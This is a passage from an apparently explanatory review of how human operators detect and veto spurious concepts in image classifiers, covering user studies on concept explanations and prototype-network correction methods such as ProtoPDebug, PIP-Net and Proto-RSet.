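Enouen and Galhotra also gave the phrases to GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model. The prompt described a spurious concept as one that is not a physical or anatomical attribute of the object, and that may occur with the label because of dataset bias without being causally related to what the object is. On average, GPT-3.5-turbo marked more concepts as spurious than the students did. There was no answer key for individual concepts, so this does not show who was right. But taken literally, the prompt's definition would count almost everything outside the animal's body as spurious, including a background cue that an ornithologist has good reason to keep. The researchers set the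 model to give the same answer every time, but this consistency is not evidence that its answers are correct.

### Long lists and misleading ones

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied how many concepts people can work with. The 125 participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and most knew little about machine learning. Each participant saw ten photographs of scenes. Those in the concept groups were given a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones present in each photograph. The interface used their ticks to compute scores for four possible classes, and they then guessed which class the model had chosen. Another group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

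| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column uses the class that scored highest given the concepts the participant ticked. With longer lists, people spent more time and missed more of the concepts that were present. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32.

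That limit does not transfer directly to a veto, because an operator reviews each concept once for the whole task and need not look for it in every photograph. The students who reviewed PIP-Net covered far more than 32 concepts. But the recognition figures give reason to be wary of long lists, and M-CBM produced 2,648 concepts for ImageNet, more than 80 times the recommended limit. Ramaswamy and colleagues also caution that developers debugging a model may accept more complexity than their participants did.

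Their other two findings concern whether the list describes the network at all. Many methods explain a network by running it on a "probe dataset", a separate collection of photographs in which people have labelled the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier with two such collections, ADE20k and Pascal. For the class "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. They also labelled 123 of the network's internal units with each collection, and 60 of them received very different labels. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

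An operator who saw only the Pascal list would probably veto "road" and might think she had caught a shortcut. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the photographs used to explain it. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and "dog" appeared in the Pascal explanation of "corn field". Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using a probe dataset that resembles the training data, but few datasets have the necessary labels.

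They also found that concepts are often harder for a network to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. They trained linear classifiers on a standard network's features and scored them by normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right images above the wrong ones, corrected for how common each concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for concepts in a widely used probe dataset and 37.5% for scene classes. On the CUB bird dataset, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The scene class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the concepts "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" scored 39.9%, 18.8% and 11.1% respectively.

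An explanation that lists "bathtub" suggests that the network first detects a bathtub and then concludes that the room is a bathroom. If it recognises bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs, it is probably using something else, and the bathtub merely tends to be there. The operator would approve "bathtub" as sensible evidence without learning what the decision was based on. A misleading explanation can even be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who saw uninformative heat maps were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than people who saw no explanation.

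### Coincidences that nobody suspects

The students in the debugging sessions knew they were looking for shortcuts. In their instructions, they read about a network that recognises wolves by snow and learned that the list of phrases included some potentially spurious candidates. A hospital operator may not receive such a warning.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people detect a spurious signal they don't already know about. They planted signals in the training images for one class, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands, a striped pattern, or a blur in the background. To check that a network relied on a signal, they added it to images that the network did not assign to that class and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called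 a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about potential spurious signals and told the other nothing. The table gives the median ratings.

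| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the explanations lowered the median for the spurious model from 4 to 3, so people had some doubt about the model but did not reject it. Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected it.

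The researchers' measurements on the models help explain this. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them by name. Otherwise, the scores for ordinary medical concepts looked much the same whether or not the model relied on the tag. TCAV did not detect the blurred background even when the researchers tested for it. Heat maps tended to highlight the tag even in models that did not use it, so an operator could veto a concept the network never used and believe she had fixed something. Adebayo and colleagues think automatic discovery is a promising solution, but they expect ACE to find only what its segmentation can cut out, which would include a tag but not a blur.

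*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply published within the year, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious signals after all. It proposes scoring different kinds of explanation on a common scale by comparing models with and without a spurious signal. This tests whether the explanations contain information about the signal. But an operator usually has no clean copy of her model to compare it with, so she may not notice a difference that the score picks up.

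People are better at telling which concepts are coincidental when they can compare a biased network with a normal one. *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2023) grouped a network's internal features into concepts without labels, and showed each concept by brightening the image regions that mattered most to it. The 24 participants from Brazil and France, 11 of them computer experts, largely agreed on which animal parts the bright regions showed. The researchers then trained a biased network on only 50 dark cats and 50 beige dogs. In eight comparisons, participants who had been given no explanation of bias in neural networks saw its concepts next to those of a normal network, and chose the network that seemed to highlight only the parts important for telling cats from dogs.

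Participants chose the normal network in 149 of 192 answers, where guessing would give about 96. Computer experts chose it 83% of the time and non-experts 73%. The number choosing it ranged from 14 of the 24 participants in one comparison to all 24 in another. This is encouraging for non-experts, but Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues did not ask anyone what the bias was. The normal network was also trained on nearly 20,000 images and the biased one on 100, so participants may have recognised a poorly trained network without noticing anything about colour.

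A more recent experiment suggests that people can overlook a coincidence even when the display makes it obvious. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks and a simulated AI system's verdict on whether each situation was dangerous. Five further photographs illustrated what the system had supposedly treated as similar. Any feature that all five shared, such as the person's distance from the tracks or the background, had mattered to the verdict. A training video had warned participants that too much similarity raises doubts about whether a system will work on other images.

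Participants rated how well the system did its job from 0 to 100. The average rating was 60.1 when the distance stayed the same across the five photographs and 48.5 when it varied. Participants also preferred systems that kept track of which way the person was turned and what the person was doing. The average rating was 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the 59 participants, 5 clearly preferred the system that ignored the background, while 14 preferred the one that used it. When the system got the distance wrong, participants on average rated it higher if it kept the background the same.

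Müller and Klausing suggest that people replaced a hard question with an easier one. When asked how well the system represents danger, participants judged which features matter to danger and ignored the others, even though the system used them. The participants were not railway experts, and the study did not use a real network. But the repetition would be harder to spot in practice, where a display might show five different places that all happen to be rural or sunny.

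Taken with the debugging sessions, this result suggests that the interface matters. The students agreed almost completely on Waterbirds when they were shown one concept on its own and asked whether it belonged to the object. Müller and Klausing's participants had to infer the concept from a set of whole scenes and then count it against the system. An operator probably needs to see the suspected concept on its own and answer a direct question about it, rather than rate the model.

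### The same concept, warranted and unwarranted

Operators sometimes disagree even when they are paying attention, because whether a concept is coincidental depends on the task. Snow is good evidence that a photograph shows winter but poor evidence that it shows a wolf. If one network does both tasks, an operator who deletes snow from its features to improve wolf recognition will make it worse at recognizing winter. Adebayo and colleagues judge a signal by whether it has a "meaningful connection" to the process that generates the data, and they add that deciding this ultimately takes domain expertise.

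People can disagree about what counts as a "meaningful connection". In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), a newer language model, Gemini 3 Pro, sorted concepts into relevant and irrelevant for each behaviour studied. The paper gives water in images of ships as an example of a spurious concept. Yet ships appear with water because they are built to float, not because of how the images were collected. Whether a network should use water as a cue depends on its job, since the cue is reasonable for counting ships at sea but could cause errors in finding ships in dry dock. Similarly, Müller and Klausing could treat the background as irrelevant because all their photographs came from one railway testing facility, but they point out that on real lines the surroundings help train drivers to judge danger.

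A concept can also be legitimate for one class and coincidental for another within a single task, which a single yes or no per concept cannot express. A finer veto is possible in principle, since a linear readout has a separate weight for each concept and class, but it is easy to get wrong. Suppose a network chooses between "wolf", "dog" and "ski slope", with these invented weights for snow:

| Class | Weight of snow | After vetoing snow for "wolf" | After vetoing it for "wolf" and "dog" |
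|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Ski slope | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Classes compete, so vetoing a concept for one class changes how that class compares with all the others. At first, full snow adds 2.0 to the wolf's lead over the dog. After the operator sets the wolf's weight to 0, snow still adds 1.0 to that lead because it lowers the dog's score. She has to change both weights to make snow neutral between the two animals. But removing the wolf's weight also increases the ski slope's advantage from snow over the wolf from 2.0 to 3.0, so the network is more likely to classify a photograph of a wolf in snow as a ski slope.

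The hardest case is a concept that looks absurd but is a real sign. For the X-ray experiments, a radiologist marked the regions that specialists inspect to estimate a child's bone age, such as the finger joints and the wrist. An operator who vetoes everything outside these regions will remove hospital tags, but also any real sign of age that radiologists have not yet noticed. If the network relies on a texture elsewhere in the hand, she cannot tell whether it is an artefact or a real sign by looking at it for longer. X-rays from other hospitals, taken with other machines, would help, because an artefact of one hospital should no longer help to predict bone age there. They would not settle every case, since the misleading asthma pattern could well recur in other hospitals.

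### Mistaken, biased and malicious operators

A wrong veto can misdirect retraining as well as waste a useful concept. When Enouen and Galhotra retrain a network after a deletion, they change the training data so that the marked concepts no longer go with the label. If the operator has marked the hooked beak by mistake, retraining will work against the best evidence in the picture. Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge that inaccurate or adversarial feedback can undermine the gains from their method, but they did not test deliberately bad feedback. They found that retraining could still work well even when users agreed little with one another, so the method evidently tolerates some ordinary disagreement.

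Bias in the operator is harder to detect than carelessness, because each biased decision may look reasonable on its own. The crowd workers whose choices worsened gender bias in the abusive-language classifier had followed their instructions. A majority vote like the one in FIND protects against one person's mistake, but not against a bias that most of the workers share. With only two reviewers, as in the debugging sessions, a vote cannot settle a disagreement.

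A malicious operator could use the same controls to remove a sign of disease from a diagnostic model, or could leave a proxy for race in place and certify the model as reviewed. Researchers have given this little attention. Sabotage can look like legitimate work. Enouen and Galhotra note that an expert may want to deliberately remove a core concept to find out what the model would use instead. A log that records only which concepts someone deleted would not distinguish the two, so it should also record the reason. Making changes easy for users to reverse, a principle from EluciDebug, would limit the damage in either case.

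The planted-signal test of Adebayo and colleagues suggests a further check that does not depend on trusting the operator. Before accepting a veto, a second person could add the concept to images that lack it and count how many predictions change. In the bird model from the first section, a landbird in a forest with no beak, water or boat scores −0.9. Adding water raises the score to 1.1 and changes the prediction to "waterbird", so the model relies on water. After the veto, adding water leaves the score at −0.9. The same test on the beak would show that vetoing it would remove something the model uses. The test can't show whether the model should use the beak, so someone who knows birds still has to review that decision.

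## How is a veto enforced in a network that compares image parts with prototypes?

After an operator vetoes a concept, the network still has to be changed. The change is easiest to follow in prototype networks, where each concept is a separate component that she can look at and switch off. These networks store representations of image parts, such as a head or a wing, and classify a new photograph by how closely its parts match the stored ones. If such a network relies on water, one of its prototypes probably shows water.

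### How ProtoPNet classifies a photograph

Most of this work builds on ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019). *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) divides ProtoPNet into three stages. In the embedding stage, the layers of an ordinary vision network reduce the photograph to a coarse grid, for example 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector **q** that describes one region of the photograph.

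The prototype stage compares every cell with every prototype **p**, which is a vector of the same length. The strength of a match is the prototype's activation:

$$\mathrm{act}(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{q}) = \log\left(\lVert \mathbf{p}-\mathbf{q}\rVert^2+1\right)-\log\left(\lVert \mathbf{p}-\mathbf{q}\rVert^2+\epsilon\right)$$

The double bars stand for the distance between the two vectors, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the activation finite when they are identical. With ε = 10⁻⁸, an exact match scores 18.4, while squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 10 score 2.4, 0.7 and 0.1. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest activation on the grid, so a patch of water counts equally wherever it lies in the picture.

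The aggregation stage is a linear readout layer, which turns these activations into class scores.

Each prototype belongs to one class. Besides rewarding right answers, the training loss has a clustering term, which pulls some part of every image close to a prototype of its own class, and a separation term, which pushes image parts away from the prototypes of other classes. A patch of sea satisfies both terms as well as a beak does if it appears in most photographs of one species and few of other species. Training also periodically replaces each prototype with the closest part of a training image from its class. This step, called projection, ties every prototype to a patch the operator can see.

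### Forbidding a prototype with ProtoPDebug

ProtoPDebug, a method by Bontempelli and colleagues, enforces a veto by training the offending prototype to represent something else, which keeps the number of prototypes the same. They consider deleting the prototype fragile for two reasons. If training continues after the deletion, another prototype can learn the same water, because water still predicts the label. If only the readout adjusts, the network may have few useful prototypes left, because a strong shortcut leaves the others poorly developed.

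The program shows the operator each prototype with the training photographs that activate it most, and highlights the matching area in each. If she flags a match as coincidental, the program cuts out the box that contains 95% of the prototype's activation in that photograph, passes the cut-out through the embedding stage, and adds the result to a set of forbidden concepts. She can forbid the concept for one class or for all classes. If she forbids snow only for "wolf", the prototypes for "wolf" must not resemble it, but snow can still be evidence for "winter". She can also mark a prototype as especially good, which adds its cut-out to a set of protected concepts.

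Training then resumes with two extra terms:

$$L_{\mathrm{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\;\max_{\mathbf{p}\in P_y,\;\mathbf{f}\in F_y}\mathrm{act}(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{f}) \qquad\qquad L_{\mathrm{remember}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\;\min_{\mathbf{p}\in P_y,\;\mathbf{g}\in G_y}\mathrm{act}(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{g})$$

N is the number of classes. For each class y, P<sub>y</sub> is the set of its prototypes, F<sub>y</sub> the set of forbidden cut-outs and G<sub>y</sub> the set of protected ones. The forgetting loss pushes apart the prototype and forbidden cut-out that match best. The remembering loss pulls together the prototype and protected cut-out that match worst. Two factors weight these terms against the ordinary training loss. The operator then reviews the new prototypes, and the rounds continue until she finds nothing more to flag.

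Bontempelli and colleagues first framed the veto as a strict constraint, under which the new network would stay as close as possible to the old one and hardly activate on anything forbidden. This was hard to optimise, so they replaced the constraint with penalties. The veto is therefore soft, like the penalty on marked pixels that Ross and colleagues proposed, and a forbidden prototype can remain if it lowers the rest of the loss enough to outweigh the penalty.

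The forbidden set also consists of examples rather than a definition. A cut-out of open blue water penalises prototypes close to it in the embedding space. If a prototype for reeds or muddy shallows lies at a squared distance of 10, its penalty is about 4% of the penalty at a squared distance of 0.1. So an operator who wants to forbid every kind of water may have to flag several kinds separately.

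### Tests on birds and radiographs

In their first test, Bontempelli and colleagues planted a shortcut in photographs of five bird species from the CUB dataset. For three of the species, they added a coloured square at a random position in every training image, using a different colour for each species. The test images had no squares. ProtoPDebug received one cut-out per colour and performed as well as a ProtoPNet trained on images without squares.

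The comparison method, IAIA-BL, penalises prototypes for activating on pixels that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. With three masks it did no better than an uncorrected ProtoPNet, and with masks for every training image it still fell short of the network trained without squares. One judgement about a concept evidently did as much as many judgements about pixels. However, a square of fixed size and colour is among the easiest concepts to forbid, since one cut-out matches every copy. Even so, ProtoPDebug sometimes relied on water, which nobody had forbidden.

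The second test used natural backgrounds. The network learned 20 species, and the corrections covered the five for which the background seemed to mislead it most. Because these were bad cases, the results don't show what the method would do for a typical species. In each round, a new group of ten lay participants judged whether the highlighted patches covered part of the bird or almost only background. A patch counted as coincidental if 80% of them said background. Participants took about six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time, which fits the earlier finding that people judge patches far more consistently than phrases.

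At first, the network had learned branches for two species and sky for a third. Most of these shortcuts disappeared after the first corrections, but the network started using the sea as a shortcut for another species. Participants accepted all the prototypes after two rounds of corrections. The table gives F1, an accuracy measure that combines missed birds and false alarms, for each species on the test images.

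| Species | ProtoPNet | ProtoPDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The prototypes also moved onto the birds. Attribution precision, the share of a prototype's strongest activation that falls on the bird, rose from 0.68 to 0.90 on average. The 0.68 seems to cover only one of the two prototypes per species, since the ten values listed for the uncorrected network average 0.72.

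These figures come from the version published at ICLR 2023. In a preprint with the same title, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) reported smaller gains, with a mean F1 of 0.62 and an attribution precision of 0.88. Results for the cliff swallow got slightly worse, and the flycatcher reached only 0.40, compared with 0.64 in the published version. Results for a single species can evidently vary a lot between debugging sessions.

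According to the preprint's appendix, the researchers froze the embedding layers, so those layers still represented water and sky as before. They also switched off projection, which moves each prototype to the nearest real image part, because it tended to bring prototypes closer to the shortcuts. Using ProtoPDebug with projection on might therefore undo part of the correction. With projection off, however, a corrected prototype no longer corresponds to one particular patch, so the operator can judge it only by the photographs it matches best.

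The third test was diagnosing COVID-19 from chest radiographs. The training images came from two collections, one of which predates the pandemic and so contains no positive cases. Any difference in how the two collections produced or annotated their images therefore helps predict the diagnosis. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and marked only obvious errors, such as prototypes that matched arms, elbows or the area outside the body. Over the debugging rounds, F1 on images from two other collections rose from 0.26 to 0.54.

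The gain is large, but the starting score was very low. The test set has 597 positive and 1,147 negative images. If F1 here is the average over the two classes, a program that called every image positive would score about 0.26, and one that guessed by coin toss would score about 0.49. The uncorrected network called far too many images positive. The corrected network relied less on the edges of the picture, but its F1 of 0.54 still made it a poor diagnostic tool. Bontempelli and colleagues suggest that an expert could improve it further by marking which parts of the lungs matter. This was also their only test of the remembering loss, which they switched off for the birds and used only in the last round here, so there is little evidence on how much it adds.

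### PIP-Net and R3

PIP-Net, a later prototype network by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, allows a more direct veto. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which uses it for comparison, describes the scoring rule. At each location in the image, all K prototypes compete for a fixed total of activation. The network keeps each prototype's highest value, s<sub>k</sub>, and computes the score for class c as

$$\mathrm{score}_c = w_{c1}s_1 + w_{c2}s_2 + \dots + w_{cK}s_K$$

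No weight w may be negative, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class. An operator vetoes a prototype by setting its weights to zero, which cannot raise any class score. The constraint on w also removes one difficulty in the earlier wolf and dog example, where snow still favoured the wolf after the veto because it counted against the dog.

The effect of a veto depends on where in the network it acts. Suppose that in a patch of lake the water prototype takes 0.90 of the activation, and the prototypes for beaks and boats take 0.05 each. If the operator sets the readout weights for water to zero, the other two stay at 0.05. If she removes the water prototype before the prototypes compete for activation, the other two rise to 0.50 each, and the lake now looks like strong evidence of a beak. Keeping a vetoed prototype in the competition is therefore useful, because it takes activation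 that would otherwise go to the permitted ones.

Nauta and colleagues applied PIP-Net to images of fractures and skin cancer in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023). The network's prototypes exposed problems in the data, such as unwanted text in X-rays and wrong labels. The paper claims to be the first to show that people can correct PIP-Net's reasoning by directly disabling unwanted prototypes.

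The number of prototypes a doctor would have to review depends heavily on the set-up. The version in *MedicalPatchNet* had 768. In one run on breast images, *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) found 48 prototypes, only 16 of them relevant to the abnormalities. The other 32 are candidates for a veto, but a radiologist would have to look at each one, because a prototype outside the marked abnormality can still show something that matters to the diagnosis.

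R3 stands for reward reweighing, reselection and retraining, the three steps in the title of a 2024 paper by Li, Netzorg and colleagues. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, summarise it as a way to turn people's feedback into a reward function, which then shapes the training loss and guides the choice of replacement prototypes. R3 steers the network toward prototypes that people would rate highly but does not prohibit any. Donnelly and colleagues group it with ProtoPDebug as methods that do not guarantee the network will meet the operator's demands.

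### Choosing another readout with Proto-RSet

The Proto-RSet method relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The collection of all models that fit well enough is called the Rashomon set. An operator who vetoes a prototype may not need to train anything new, because the set may already contain a good model that doesn't use that prototype.

Nobody can list every good ProtoPNet, since the embedding stage has far too many parameters. Proto-RSet therefore starts from one trained ProtoPNet, fixes its embedding and its prototypes, and varies only the readout weights **w**. Finding the best readout is then an ordinary logistic regression, whose loss has the shape of a bowl with its lowest point at some **w**\*. Near that point, the loss is approximately

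$$L(\mathbf{w}) \approx L(\mathbf{w}^*)+\tfrac12(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}^*)^{\top}\mathbf{H}\,(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}^*)$$

The matrix **H**, called the Hessian, describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from **w**\*, singly or together. Whoever runs the method also sets the highest acceptable loss, θ. Donnelly and colleagues set it 10% above the minimum in most of their experiments. The acceptable readouts are those for which

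$$(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}^*)^{\top}\mathbf{H}\,(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}^*)\le 2\,\big(\theta-L(\mathbf{w}^*)\big)$$

These readouts fill an ellipsoid centred on **w**\*, and every point inside it is a complete readout layer.

For a ProtoPNet with 200 classes and 10 prototypes per class, a full readout has 400,000 weights, and **H** would have 160 billion entries. Proto-RSet lets each prototype count only toward its own class. This leaves 2,000 weights and reduces **H** to 4 million entries, which a computer can store easily. Vetoing a prototype then requires removing only one weight.

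The readouts that give the vetoed prototype j a weight of zero form a hyperplane, a flat slice through the space of weights. If the hyperplane cuts the ellipsoid of acceptable readouts, the intersection contains every acceptable readout that ignores the prototype. The intersection is also an ellipsoid, so the operator can veto further prototypes in the same way. If the hyperplane misses the ellipsoid, every readout without the prototype exceeds the permitted loss, and Proto-RSet reports that the prototype cannot be removed.

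A small example shows what decides this. Suppose a waterbird class has a beak prototype with a weight of 1.0 and a water prototype with a weight of 2.0. The lowest loss is 0.50, the limit is 0.55, and with the beak first

$$\mathbf{H}=\begin{pmatrix}0.10 & 0.08\\ 0.08 & 0.08\end{pmatrix}$$

Setting the water weight to zero and leaving the beak's weight unchanged raises the loss by ½ × 0.08 × 2² = 0.16, to 0.66, well over the limit. But changing the beak's weight to 2.6 as well gives the best readout on the hyperplane. Its loss is only 0.532, so the veto is possible.

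This works because the off-diagonal entry, 0.08, is large. It measures how much the two prototypes activate on the same photographs, and so how well one can stand in for the other. If it were 0.02, the best available readout would have a loss of 0.652, and Proto-RSet would reject the veto. In general, the smallest possible increase in loss is

$$\frac{(w_j^*)^2}{2\,(\mathbf{H}^{-1})_{jj}}$$

A prototype is hard to veto if it has a large weight and no good substitute. Donnelly and colleagues show one real case in which removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different.

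An operator can also require a prototype by giving it a minimum weight. The acceptable readouts then no longer form an ellipsoid, so she has to finish her vetoes before she requires any prototypes. If her demands leave no acceptable readout, the program can draw random patches from the training images as new candidate prototypes, compute a new ellipsoid, and reapply her demands.

### How well the vetoes worked

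Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on photographs of birds, cars and dogs, with six networks for each. Computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes in every case. They then removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes, one after another. Test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and each removal took a few seconds at most.

A simpler method, "hard removal", may preserve accuracy just as well. It deletes the vetoed prototypes and refits all the other readout weights. The paper's text reports that accuracy also held under this method, although a figure caption attributes the result to a different baseline. The main advantages of Proto-RSet over hard removal seem to be its speed and its warning when a veto would hurt performance too much. Retraining the readout with only a penalty on the vetoed prototypes was less reliable because their weights grew back.

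Bontempelli and colleagues had warned that a network usually predicts poorly if only its readout is refitted. Donnelly and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because the warning was about a network that depends on one strong shortcut. Donnelly and colleagues removed random prototypes from networks with 8 to 16 per class, where a substitute was probably available, whereas ProtoPDebug's networks had two per class.

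The user study came closer to a real veto. The researchers put coloured squares into the training images of 100 of the 200 CUB species and deliberately chose a network that had overfitted to them. Participants recruited through Prolific had to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. The 31 people in the analysis removed 80.8 prototypes on average in sessions of 33.6 minutes. The researchers then ran three other methods on the same lists of removals.

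| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 min | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Deletion, then retraining the readout | 8.4 min | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| Plain deletion | 0.0 min | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 min | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

ProtoPDebug had the best average but also by far the widest spread, so an operator could not rely on the result. Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast, even though its time includes the many small updates during each session and the other methods ran only once.

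The participants did less well than the table suggests. The network had 1,509 prototypes, and the researchers considered 27 of them clearly tied to a square. Of the 51 people who finished, the researchers excluded 20 because they had found fewer than three of the 27 or had removed more than two prototypes from images without a square. The remaining 31 removed three times as many prototypes as the researchers had listed. Some of the extra prototypes may have depended partly on a square, but removing others was probably a mistake, and Proto-RSet carried out those removals just as efficiently.

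The accuracy column is also a limited test of the vetoes, because the validation images had no squares. A prototype for orange squares finds no good match in such an image, so removing it can do little to improve the prediction. The loss of 0.5 points shows that the vetoes did little harm to ordinary accuracy. They could hardly repair the damage that the squares did during training, because a new readout leaves the bird prototypes as they were. The veto should prevent the network from naming the wrong species when an orange object appears beside some other bird. Testing that would require images with squares on the wrong birds.

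### What the guarantee covers

Proto-RSet guarantees that a vetoed prototype has a weight of exactly zero, but it guarantees nothing about what the other prototypes represent. To compare it with ProtoPDebug, Donnelly and colleagues applied the choices of one participant, who had found all 27 listed prototypes, using each method. Afterwards, 21 of the network's prototypes still focused mostly on a square with ProtoPDebug, compared with 7 with Proto-RSet. Proto-RSet would have removed those 7 as well if the participant had flagged them, while ProtoPDebug doesn't guarantee that flagged prototypes are removed. Even with the choices of one of the most successful participants, the network still used some of the forbidden concept.

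Proto-RSet can make this problem worse because, when it removes a prototype, it tends to shift weight to prototypes that activate on the same photographs. The closest proxy for a forbidden concept therefore often takes its place. In the small example, the beak's weight rose from 1.0 to 2.6. The calculation would be the same if the first prototype showed a beach instead of a beak, and the network would then replace one background cue with another. An operator should therefore check the weights again after each veto, which Proto-RSet makes quick.

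She may also be unable to see the problem. The display draws a box around the area where a prototype matches best, but in a deep network each cell of the grid can draw on a much larger region of the photograph. A prototype whose box covers a bird's wing could respond partly to the water around it. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge standing concerns about how interpretable ProtoPNets are and leave them to future versions of the network.

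*Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes errors in a model's concepts from errors in how it combines them, which need different corrections. Proto-RSet corrects the combination. If the wing prototype also responds partly to water, the concept is at fault, and every readout in the ellipsoid inherits that fault. ProtoPDebug tries to change the concepts, but it uses a penalty that may not succeed.

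The other half of the guarantee, that performance will hold, refers to training loss. It is also approximate, because the ellipsoid only estimates the true shape of the loss. The larger concern is that the training data contain the coincidence the operator wants to remove. On Waterbirds, for example, a readout that ignores the background may well have a higher training loss. In the user study, Donnelly and colleagues raised the limit from 10% to 20% above the minimum loss because the squares had made training loss a less accurate guide.

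### When the data contradict the operator

The clearest case of a rejected veto comes from a network that classifies skin lesions. Donnelly and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with 21 prototypes on HAM10000, a collection of 11,720 images in seven diagnostic categories. The researchers, who were not acting as medical experts, picked out 10 prototypes that missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, which left 12, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%.

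Proto-RSet reported that every acceptable readout needed the tenth prototype, even though that prototype looked coincidental. The researchers checked this warning by deleting the prototype by hand, computing a new ellipsoid, and repeating the other removals. Accuracy fell to 57.9%. They conclude that the method had correctly identified an unreasonable change.

The fall in accuracy shows that the network needed the prototype to do well on this collection, but not that the prototype represents a sign of disease. If the training and test images share an artefact, for example because one clinic photographed most of the lesions of one type, a network that stops using the artefact will do worse on both. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records would produce the same warning, and the doctor would be right to insist on the veto in that case. The warning shows how much accuracy a veto loses on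 data like the training data. An operator who objects to a concept because it disadvantages a protected group may decide to accept that loss.

*GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) adds a related warning to a prototype network for chest X-rays. The doctor draws a box on the image and names the finding that the network should see there, rather than forbidding a concept. Before applying this feedback, the program averages how well the prototypes for each finding match the inside of the box. It warns the doctor if another finding's average exceeds that of the named finding by more than 0.05.

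At a favourable setting, the check caught 85% of simulated mistakes, but it caught far fewer when the researchers limited false alarms to a level a clinic could tolerate. Because the check compares the doctor's opinion with the network's own reading of the image, it also produces a warning when she is right and the network has misread the region, which is when her correction is most valuable.

An operator who meets such a warning from Proto-RSet needs evidence from outside the training set. In the skin-lesion case, she could collect images in which the suspicious feature appears equally often with every diagnosis. If the network did better on those images without the prototype, she would have good reason to overrule the warning. The loss of accuracy would still mean that the remaining prototypes are too weak and the network needs new ones before anyone relies on it.

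## Is deleting a concept enough, or must the network be retrained?

In some networks, concepts are words or short phrases instead of image patches. An operator can then delete a concept by setting its weights in the readout to zero. Deletion alone made models more reliable in some experiments and much worse in others. The outcome depends on what the remaining concepts represent and how heavily the model relied on the deleted one.

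### Scoring an image against words

The phrases that the students reviewed in the debugging sessions came from a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, or Post-hoc CBM. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, designed it to convert a network that someone has already trained. The network turns an image x into activations f(x). Each concept i has a direction **c**<sub>i</sub> in the same space, and its score measures how far the image lies along that direction:

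$$s_i(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot \mathbf{c}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{c}_i\rVert^2}$$

The training of the linear readout includes a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, which leaves the operator a short list to read.

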